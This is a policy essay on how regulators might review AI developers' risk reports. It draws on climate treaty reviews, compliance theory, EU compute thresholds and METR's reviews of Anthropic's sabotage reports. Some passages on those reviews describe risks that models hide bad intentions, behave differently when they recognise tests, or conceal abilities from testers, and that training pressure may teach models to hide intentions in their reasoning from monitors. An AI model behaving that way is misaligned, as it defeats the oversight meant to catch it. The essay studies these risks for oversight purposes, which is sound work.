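On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about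 safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and permission to talk to an evaluator does not entitle an employee to share everything. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a researcher lost his job over contacts he understood to be part of that job. Colleagues who cannot tell what he did wrong have good reason to say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI's decision was fair. METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors about five weeks after the dismissals, so its staff now depend on those colleagues for candid answers.

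Existing whistleblower law may do little to protect employees who speak to reviewers. California's SB 53 protects certain disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. It does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. It also covers only serious dangers and breaches of the law, whereas most useful remarks to a reviewer are more ordinary, such as that a test ran for only two days because the release date had moved.

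A written agreement between the developer and its evaluators could prevent much of this uncertainty. It could list the subjects employees may discuss freely, name someone to decide doubtful cases quickly, and rule out discipline for good-faith answers within those limits. If AI evaluators had to keep confidential answers secret, as the climate reviewers do, a developer would have less reason to restrict what its staff tell them. It could still openly refuse to share something, and the evaluators could record the refusal in their report.

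## Carrying out a review of an AI developer's report

An AI regulator with qualified reviewers and a common format could work in much the same order as the Paris reviews, starting with the quick checks so that specialists can concentrate on what the report leaves unclear.

| Step | Main choice | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Return an incomplete report, or start reviewing it anyway | Every field contains text, but some of the text does not answer the question |
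| Internal consistency | Which figures to recalculate | Reviewers check the easy sums and never test the argument for releasing the model |
| Comparison with earlier reports | How far back to go | A change of method looks like a change in the model |
| Written questions | A few precise questions or many general ones | A vague question gets a vague assurance |
| Session with staff | Whether to insist on the people who ran the tests | The company sends managers who know only the summary |
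| Draft findings | How to grade their importance | A long list buries the finding that matters |
| Developer's reply | Whether the developer may revise its report before publication | The developer deletes a disputed claim instead of supporting it |
| Publication | Who decides what to redact | A redaction removes the evidence for a finding |
| Check in the next report | Whether to keep some of the same reviewers | A new model replaces the old one, and nobody asks about the old findings |

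Reviewers should also compare the report with what the developer has published elsewhere. Similarly, under UNFCCC guidance on the EU's joint climate target, climate reviewers check whether each member state has reported the same information as the EU, and issue a recommendation if it has not. For an AI developer, the obvious documents to compare are its system card and the framework it publishes in California. A mismatch is not always an error, because the EU and California count training computation differently.

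### A model just below the EU threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer estimates that training its model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25, so it releases the model without notifying the European Commission. A model below the threshold normally needs no notification or Model Report, so the review can start only when the AI Office asks for the technical documentation.

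The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training computation. The developer used the *architecture-based* method, which for many large language models comes down to a short formula:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because, for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

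6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The *hardware-based* method is the multiplication of chips, speed and running time, with an allowance for chips that run below their peak speed. The developer's records show 7,500 chips running for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. After that allowance, each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

7,500 × (4.32 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

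This documentation would pass a completeness check because every field has an entry. But a reviewer who does both calculations finds that the results differ by about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and that the legal threshold lies between them.

The two figures may differ without any dishonesty by the developer. The formula covers only the tokens the developer enters, so if the 15 trillion tokens are from pre-training alone, it misses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hardware records cover everything the chips did, including work the developer doesn't have to count. The Commission's guidelines sort the main items as follows.

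| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a separate model whose outputs this one learns from |
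| | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

The last exclusion could explain most of the gap. Developers often delete intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. If this developer did so throughout the model, it repeated about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.0 × 10^24 in total. Subtracting those from the hardware figure leaves 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still just under the threshold. But if a little over a quarter of the gap was reinforcement learning or private synthetic data, the model is over it. The reviewers cannot tell which from the documentation, so they have to ask:

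> You report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, based on parameters and training tokens, but your hardware records imply about 1.3 × 10^25. Please explain the difference. How much of it comes from (a) fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, (b) generating synthetic data, including discarded samples, (c) recalculating intermediate results, and (d) tests and abandoned experiments? Please attach the job logs that support each amount.

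This question asks the developer for four amounts, which have to add up to the gap, and for the records behind them, whereas a question such as "Are you confident in your estimate?" would invite the answer "yes".

Suppose the developer replies that the 15 trillion tokens covered only pre-training. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data took another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the remaining 2.2 × 10^24 or so went on recalculation and tests. The total that counts is then 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the reviewers can draft a finding:

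> The reported total omits 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, which count under the guidelines. Including them brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act. The team recommends that the developer correct the figure, document how it separated the computation that counts from the rest, and notify the Commission under Article 52.

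If the developer could not say how it had used its chips during that time, the finding would be about its records. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

### When a discrepancy is worth pursuing

The same relative gap would not change the developer's duties if the model were three times as large. The developer would report 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and its hardware records would imply 3.9 × 10^25. The difference of 1.2 × 10^25 is larger than the EU threshold, but both figures are already above that threshold.

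Reviewers need a materiality threshold, a size below which they don't pursue an error. The climate rules mostly express thresholds as percentages, but a single percentage would work badly for AI developers' reports.

| Reported total (FLOP) | Total from hardware records (FLOP) | Gap | Could a correction change the developer's duties? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 44% | Yes | Ask now |
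| 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 5% | Yes | Ask now |
| 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 44% | No | Ask for an explanation in the next report |
| 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 45% | No | Ask for an explanation in the next report |

A better test is whether correcting the error could change a legal duty or the decision to release the model.

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method they judge to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, that allows a true value anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer that reports a total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP can therefore meet the accuracy standard and still be wrong about whether its model is above the 10^25 threshold. The AI Office could sensibly ask for hardware records when a reported total falls in that range.

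The range would move if the Commission changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

Pulles proposed a similar way to save effort in climate reviews, in which teams would pay little attention to small issues if the inventory as a whole followed the five reporting principles. That would be riskier for the safety tests in an AI report, because a detail as small as the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two models. Reviewers can judge whether leaving out such a detail is material only after working out what the test result is supposed to prove.

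### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest precedents are three reviews that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, carried out for Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models taking harmful actions of their own accord that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy, and the company published it with an internal review and one by METR.

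The table draws on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Section on automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first documents to publication | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
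| Non-public evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, results of internal monitoring |
| Main objection | The tests might miss bad intentions that the model does not put into words | The model may recognise tests and behave differently in them | A survey of 16 employees was too weak to support the conclusion |
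| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | Fell from 23 to 12 | 8 issues removed, plus one that private answers had already settled | 2 issues removed in anticipation of a correction |
| Redactions in Anthropic's report | Small, each marked in the text | Five | None for METR to comment on |

METR graded each issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion. An issue was minor if it was very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant if it added real uncertainty but left the conclusion unchanged, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. This materiality test for arguments suits safety reports better than the Paris distinction between "shall" and "should". METR found no critical issues and agreed with Anthropic each time that the overall risk was low.

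**Questions and interviews.** For the pilot report, METR began with an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, since they might notice a false one. It also arranged to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One person is a very small sample, but a regulator could easily use the same method and interview more people.

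The checklist's most useful result came from a follow-up question. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to hide such intentions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this evidence in the draft.

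In private answers during the March 2026 review, Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in the other experiments.

In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. METR compared this with the company's own system card, which showed that five of them had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic had contacted those five to clarify what they meant. In March, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers, and objected that contacting only them might have pressured them.

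That account was slightly wrong. While reviewing another Anthropic report that used the same survey, METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue and proposed more accurate wording. An earlier careful review had missed the error, and METR found it only by examining the survey again.

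METR also obtained the questionnaire, in which the most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a risk of 1 per cent or 49 per cent. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed with the report's conclusion because of METR's own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

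This outside evidence was available because the models were already on the market. A regulator that reviews a report before the model is released will not have it, so it will depend more on what the developer provides.

**Revisions.** METR wrote two versions of each 2026 review, the first covering Anthropic's original report and the second taking account of Anthropic's revisions. It recommends that readers use the first. A regulator should do the same, because if it published only a review of the revised report, readers could not tell whether the developer had written a good report or had needed a lot of help.

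The shrinking lists of issues are good evidence that developers respond to review, but the counts don't show exactly how many issues developers fixed in their reports. The final list for the pilot report included some issues that were not in the earlier draft, so the fall from 23 to 12 understates how many Anthropic resolved. In March, METR dropped some issues because of explanations that Anthropic gave it privately and did not add to its report, so readers have to take METR's word for them. In the updated May review, METR removed the issue about the missing survey answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, and someone still has to check that such corrections appear.

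**Redactions.** METR assessed the scope of the redactions in the two sabotage reports, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any removed passage was material to a disagreement. It found them reasonable overall. For the pilot report, it asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed, and the company added a description of what it had shared. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, a minor point that only a reader with the full text could have raised.

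Anthropic also checked METR's reviews before publication. METR reported only one resulting change, to the wording of a minor issue in March. But Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either 2026 review. There is no sign that it used this power, but readers cannot know whether METR could have published a damning review. Anthropic has no such veto over the METR staff now working inside the company.

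### Other developers and safety frameworks

Published reviews of other developers' own risk reports are harder to find. METR had used a similar assurance checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR wrote the risk assessment itself instead of reviewing one by each company. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator could require such a statement in every published review.

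Outsiders can also review a report without a formal arrangement. In September 2026 MCNAIR, an independent group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic can ignore such advice, and it can also choose to have no formal review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

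Reviewers need a different standard for a company's safety framework, because it contains few figures to recalculate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers one for a single part of the framework, the assignment of responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The study interprets the Code's rules on this and turns them into a detailed checklist. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

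A reviewer can check in the framework whether the developer has assigned all four. The session with staff is a better place to ask whether those people have adequate resources. A framework may give a head of risk the authority to delay a release, but the reviewer has to ask that person what happened the last time they tried to.

In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and says that the AI Office may set out a common approach. METR's severity grades and its practice of publishing two versions would be good starting points.

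### Errors that reviewers find and miss

This procedure is good at finding gaps, contradictions and weak reasoning. Reviewers can notice a missing test, compare two estimates of training computation, or ask whether a survey of 16 people can support a conclusion about catastrophic risk. Developers can often correct such problems within weeks.

Checking reported figures against each other is poor at finding a falsehood that is consistent across them. If the developer in the invented case had entered 5,200 chips instead of 7,500, both methods would have given 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. METR faced a similar problem with the pilot report. Anthropic gave it estimates of how much the effective computation behind Anthropic's models had grown, but METR could not directly verify them.

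Reviewers also struggle with facts that nobody recorded. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its automated misuse filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months. A reviewer could not have found the gap in an earlier report, because the people who wrote it did not know.

A good question may still lead a developer to discover such a fact, as METR's question about training pressure did. Reviewers could ask how the company would know if a filter stopped working, and when it last checked. In 2025, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because how far reviewers can trust a statement that it found no worrying incidents depends on how well it searched for them.

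Businesses that build products on a model may notice problems its developer has missed. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, they can complain to the AI Office if they believe the developer has broken the rules. Reviewers should read those complaints before they write their questions.

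## What review without penalties cannot achieve

Anthropic volunteered for METR's reviews and revised its reports in response. A regulator would also have to review developers that don't want to be reviewed. Whether advice can improve their reports depends on why the reports fall short. Scholars of international treaties have disagreed about much the same question since the 1990s.

### Two theories of why parties break rules

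*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. It gives three more common causes: treaty language is often ambiguous, some governments lack the means to do what they promised, and the social and economic changes that a treaty requires take time. Political scientists call this the managerial theory, because it treats a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Its remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each country is doing. The Paris review applies most of them.

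Chayes and Chayes also explain why a government would comply without a threat. Officials don't have time to reconsider every week whether a treaty is worth following, so they follow the rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests and feel some obligation to keep their word. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Chayes and Chayes present the tendency to comply only as a plausible working assumption, because nobody can measure how often countries comply in general.

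Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this shows penalties are unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare the reasoning they doubt to that of a school official who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears no more wrong notes than in a district that kept them, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

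They therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept agreements are shallow. The SALT II arms treaty allowed each superpower to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts.

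Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the history of trade fits the pattern. Countries had authorised retaliation only once under the old world trade rules. When they agreed on much deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic.

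The enforcement theory holds that cheating is often deliberate and that only the prospect of punishment prevents it. One of its best examples is the naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, which is hard to explain by vague wording or a lack of skill.

The two theories are partly compatible. Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, and Downs and colleagues accept that shallow agreements need little enforcement. They disagree about which kind of case is typical, and the answer may well differ between AI developers and governments.

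### Which theory fits AI developers

Ambiguity is a problem in AI reporting. Developers have no agreed way to count training computation across jurisdictions, and California's law sets no standard for a summary of safety tests. If a reviewer explains what to include, developers will often provide it.

Lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse for the leading AI developers, which have far more money and technical staff than Ghana's inventory team. But no company can report a measurement that nobody knows how to make, such as how likely a model is to conceal its abilities from testers. Small safety teams may also be working to meet a release date. Some of the faults METR found, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", could easily have resulted from haste.

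Other omissions look deliberate, most clearly the sketchy summaries of training data in the EU. A developer generally knows where it got its data and could describe the sources with little effort, but it fears copyright claims, and clearer instructions would not remove that fear.

| What is missing from the report | Likely reason | What advice can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts in a test | Nobody asked for it | Usually fixes the problem |
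| Fine-tuning, from the computation total | The counting rule is complicated | Usually fixes it, unless the true total would trigger new duties |
| How likely the model is to conceal abilities | No reliable test exists | Spreads the best available methods |
| Detailed sources of training data | They could support a copyright claim | Very little |
| A test result that might delay the release | Delay costs sales | Very little |

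Depth also matters when interpreting compliance figures. California lets developers include their transparency report in a system card, which many of them were already publishing before the law existed. Even full compliance would therefore be little evidence that developers would obey a rule requiring them to publish something they don't want to. Voluntary cooperation already fell short when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of July 2026.

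The managerial theory's claim that organizations follow rules by routine probably fits companies even better than governments. A large company has lawyers and compliance staff who do this, and an engineer who wants to leave something out has to get past them. But a legislature can impose a reporting duty on a developer that opposed it, whereas a government can refuse to sign a treaty that does not suit it. Developers can still lobby for weaker duties before a bill passes, which tends to produce the shallow rules that Downs and colleagues describe.

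### A simple model of disclosure

The enforcement theory can be reduced to a small calculation. Suppose a developer knows a damaging fact and is deciding whether to leave it out of its report. It gains G from the omission, for instance in sales or avoided lawsuits. The chance that somebody discovers the omission is p. If that happens, the developer pays a penalty S and suffers a loss of reputation R. A purely calculating developer omits the fact if:

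G > p × (S + R)

In this invented example, a developer gains 10 arbitrary units by omitting information and loses 20 in reputation if the omission is discovered. Review raises the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.4.

| | Expected cost without review (p = 0.1) | Expected cost with review (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (S = 0) | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Penalty of 10 (S = 10) | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |

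Omission stops being worthwhile only when the expected cost exceeds 10, which in this example requires both review and a penalty. Review alone raises the expected cost by 6, compared with 1 for the penalty alone. A regulator that used penalties without review would have to set S above 80 to deter the omission.

If the developer stood to gain only 7 from concealment, review alone would be enough to make it disclose the fact. Facilitative review can therefore deter minor concealment, but it fails when the developer has the most to gain from hiding a fact, which is when a regulator most needs to know it.

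An omission damages a developer's reputation less when fewer people learn of it. If the reviewers' findings stay between the regulator and the developer, customers and journalists never hear of the omission, and R might fall from 20 to 5. The expected loss with review is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 without a penalty and 0.4 × 15 = 6 with one, and neither is enough to deter the omission. The AI Office's dialogues and California's filings on internal use are confidential. Confidentiality helps because developers may show reviewers material they would never publish, but a regulator that promises it needs larger penalties to get the same deterrence.

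The formula assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if somebody finds out. In another paper, which Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that likely discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a cheat who is found out loses the benefit. On that assumption, the developer gets G only if nobody discovers the omission, and it omits the fact if:

(1 − p) × G > p × (S + R)

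With review and no penalty, the left side is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 8, so the developer discloses. Timing largely determines which formula applies. If reviewers find the omission before the model's release, the developer may lose everything it hoped to gain. If they take 18 months, as in Portugal's review, the developer will already have sold the model. A quick review without penalties could therefore deter more than a slow one with modest fines.

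The model also assumes that review raises the chance of discovery, p, which is true only for facts that leave some trace in the documents or in what employees say. If a developer has made all its figures agree, p may stay at 0.1 however many experts read them. The model covers only deliberate omissions, not those of a developer that misunderstood the rule. Advice is the obvious remedy for a misunderstanding, and a fine would be rather harsh.

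### Missing climate reports and the Paris compliance committee

The climate regime is a real case where S is zero. Countries that fail to report come before the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC), a body of experts from all regions that describes itself as non-adversarial and non-punitive.

The committee can act without a country's permission if the country has not submitted a mandatory report or has not taken part in the public questioning. If a country's report departs seriously from the rules, the committee can act only with the country's consent. Even then, it may consider only "significant and persistent inconsistencies" that appear in the expert reviewers' recommendations. According to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), the committee had looked at 43 expert reports by July 2026 but was still working out what counts as significant and persistent.

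The committee's measures are mild. It can talk with a country about its difficulties, help the country approach bodies that provide money or training, make recommendations, and suggest an action plan. Its strongest measure is a formal finding of fact, for example that a report is missing.

The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Most were about national climate plans rather than transparency reports. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) counts 171 cases about plans and credits the committee's work with helping to bring in 106 of those plans. About 59 cases were still open in August 2026.

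That is a good result if the committee caused it, but nobody knows how many plans countries would have submitted anyway. They submitted 75 plans between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the annual climate conference, when a government without a plan is most conspicuous. They submitted only ten more between March and July. By 18 November, during the next conference, they had submitted another 18, according to the draft decision from the COP 31 Presidency. The conferences may have prompted at least as many submissions as the committee's letters did.

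The committee's figures on transparency reports allow a rough comparison of countries that must report with the least developed countries and small island states, which may report at their discretion.

| Situation in July 2026 | Countries | Submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is mandatory | 119 | 105 | 88% |
| Reporting is at the country's discretion | 75 | 28 | 37% |

Countries with a duty to report submitted almost nine out of ten required reports, though they faced no penalty for failing to and many reports were late. They reported more often than countries with discretion, which favours the managerial theory. But the countries with discretion are mostly poorer or smaller, and many would have reported less often even under a duty, so the gap is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

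The remaining cases are harder. The committee received 13 overdue mandatory reports between October 2025 and March 2026, but only one country completed its reporting in the next three and a half months. Twelve countries that owed a plan, a report or both had never answered the committee's letters. Its members disagreed about whether to name them, put off the decision in March and again in July, and instead invited the twelve to a consultation in September. Anyone can use the UN's public lists to work out which countries have not reported, so naming them would add little except official disapproval. If a body set up to promote compliance hesitates to express even that, it gives up most of the R in the model as well as the S.

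Some countries probably don't report because they lack the capacity. The committee has been collecting the difficulties they describe and has produced a guide to the help available. But lack of capacity does not explain every gap. According to Climate Strategies, the United States came last among the wealthier developed countries for following the reporting rules in an earlier round of climate reports, mainly because it did not submit a report due under the first Trump administration. It had been compiling detailed emissions inventories for years, so it clearly had the capacity to report. Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019), in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, warned before the Paris reviews began that the system was not equipped to deal with political unwillingness to take part.

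### Has transparency changed what countries do?

The Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own targets and has a weak compliance system. Supporters hoped that transparency would make up for this, because other governments and campaigners could use the information to put pressure on countries that fell behind (van Deursen and Gupta, 2024, *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*).

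Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues (2025), in *Climate transparency’s unmet promises*, conclude that the promised benefits have not appeared. They examine three.

First, review without penalties cannot hold a country to account. That requires an agreed standard of performance and a judgement about whether the country has met it. Governments have never agreed on what counts as a fair or ambitious effort, and expert reviewers are not allowed to make that judgement. Climate finance reporting has a similar gap, because governments have no common definition of climate finance. Weikmans and colleagues point out that a country may report a $50 million loan at face value, so that it looks the same as a $50 million grant. Because the rules allow this, reviewers cannot object.

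The second promised benefit is stronger climate policy. Gupta and colleagues find no link between how much a country reports and how ambitious its policies are, though there should be one if reporting led to action. They quote a 2021 report in which India complained that decades of reporting by rich countries had "produced scant results by their own standards".

The third is money for developing countries, which are supposed to attract funds by reporting their needs. Yet Kenya and the Philippines are among the largest recipients of climate finance despite submitting very few reports.

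Gupta and colleagues make a strong case that the benefits are unproven, but their evidence does not show that transparency has failed. Their short opinion article appeared in April 2025, when the Paris reviews had barely begun, so it draws mostly on the older systems. They acknowledge that many things influence a country's ambition. Some countries might have done even less if nobody had been reading their reports. Still, countries have been reporting for about thirty years, and transparency took the largest share of the UN climate secretariat's core budget in 2024, so it is fair to expect its supporters to produce some evidence of its benefits.

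Even a clear link between reporting and ambition would not show that reporting makes countries more ambitious. Climate Strategies suggests that ambitious countries may instead be more willing to report. Similarly, careful AI developers may publish more because they have less to hide, in which case forcing a careless developer to publish would not necessarily make it careful.

A weak rule can also fail even when everyone complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that countries in the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Similarly, a developer could follow every line of an undemanding safety framework and the framework could still fail, but a reviewer who may only check compliance would have nothing to report.

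### Reported pollution and measured pollution

Companies might behave differently from governments, and the best evidence on company-reported data comes from American factories. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, plants estimate how much of each listed chemical they release, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Plants can be fined for breaking the reporting rules, but nobody reviews each report the way climate experts review national greenhouse gas inventories. The program became famous because reported releases fell steeply after publication began, which many people took as proof that disclosure shames companies into cleaning up.

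De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the chemical releases that plants reported with measurements from the EPA's own air monitors. When plants reported large falls, the concentrations of those chemicals in the air did not always fall by a similar amount.

They also examined the first digits of the figures. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce it. For chemicals whose monitor readings followed the pattern, the plants' reports should have followed it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not.

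Neither test proves that any particular plant lied. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, and a plant that rounds its estimates can disturb the pattern of first digits without intending to deceive. But the results give reason to doubt that a fall in reported pollution reflects an equal fall in actual pollution. In terms of the model, the possible penalty and the large public audience were weak incentives to report accurately, because anyone was unlikely to discover a false figure.

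An AI regulator could not easily copy either method. No public monitor records what happens inside a developer's data centre, and AI reports contain too few figures for a first-digit test.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had drawn up, on matters such as safety testing, security and research, with no penalties for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and checked each company's public disclosures against it.

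OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights against theft, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54 per cent, so companies differed mainly in whether they disclosed anything about their security.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that never described it would also score zero. Companies have a good reason to withhold security details, which can help an attacker, but they could have published the standard they follow or named an outside auditor without helping anyone steal a model. The scores also compare very different businesses, since the signatories included software firms and a chipmaker as well as developers of leading models.

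The main limitation for the debate about facilitative review is that the companies had no reviewer. Nobody asked the 11 companies why they had published nothing about security, so their silence is compatible with either theory. Some may have had something to hide, and others may not have known what would count. The scores are best read as a baseline for what companies disclose without penalties or review. A reviewer could test the managerial theory with little effort by writing to each of the 11 and counting how many scores rose within a year.

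The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no clear sign that disclosure has improved steadily since then.

### The case for review without penalties

Defenders of facilitative review can accept much of this criticism, since they do not claim that experts can make a company reveal what it is determined to hide. They argue that review has other benefits, which take longer to appear and which penalties might endanger.

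One benefit is capacity. Officials who collect data on their country's progress may notice for the first time how far it is from its target, as Weikmans and colleagues explain. Similarly, METR's question led Anthropic to look again at its training and find evidence it had missed. Repetition also helps, because a developer that has to describe its safety tests every six months will probably assign people to keep the records, and those people will notice when a test is missing. The managerial theory is most persuasive here because it explains how even a company that had always been honest could improve. The evidence from developing countries' emissions inventories is consistent with this theory, although much of the improvement there came before any expert review.

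Review without penalties also encourages participation. The Center for Global Sustainability sees the first round of Paris reports as a sign that a wide range of governments take their responsibilities seriously. Many of those governments would never have accepted a system that could punish them. The argument is stronger for what AI developers do voluntarily than for reporting required by law, which they cannot avoid without leaving the market. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let METR's staff in, for example, and either company might reconsider if the evaluators' findings led directly to a fine.

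The benefit with the best evidence so far is a public record that others can use. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, used the Paris reports to examine whether the largest economies are on track to meet their targets (Elliott 2026, *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*). The official reviewers are not allowed to make that kind of judgement. Weikmans and colleagues list other possible users, including opposition politicians, national auditors and people who sue their governments over climate policy. Countries may find a court ruling harder to ignore than an expert's encouragement.

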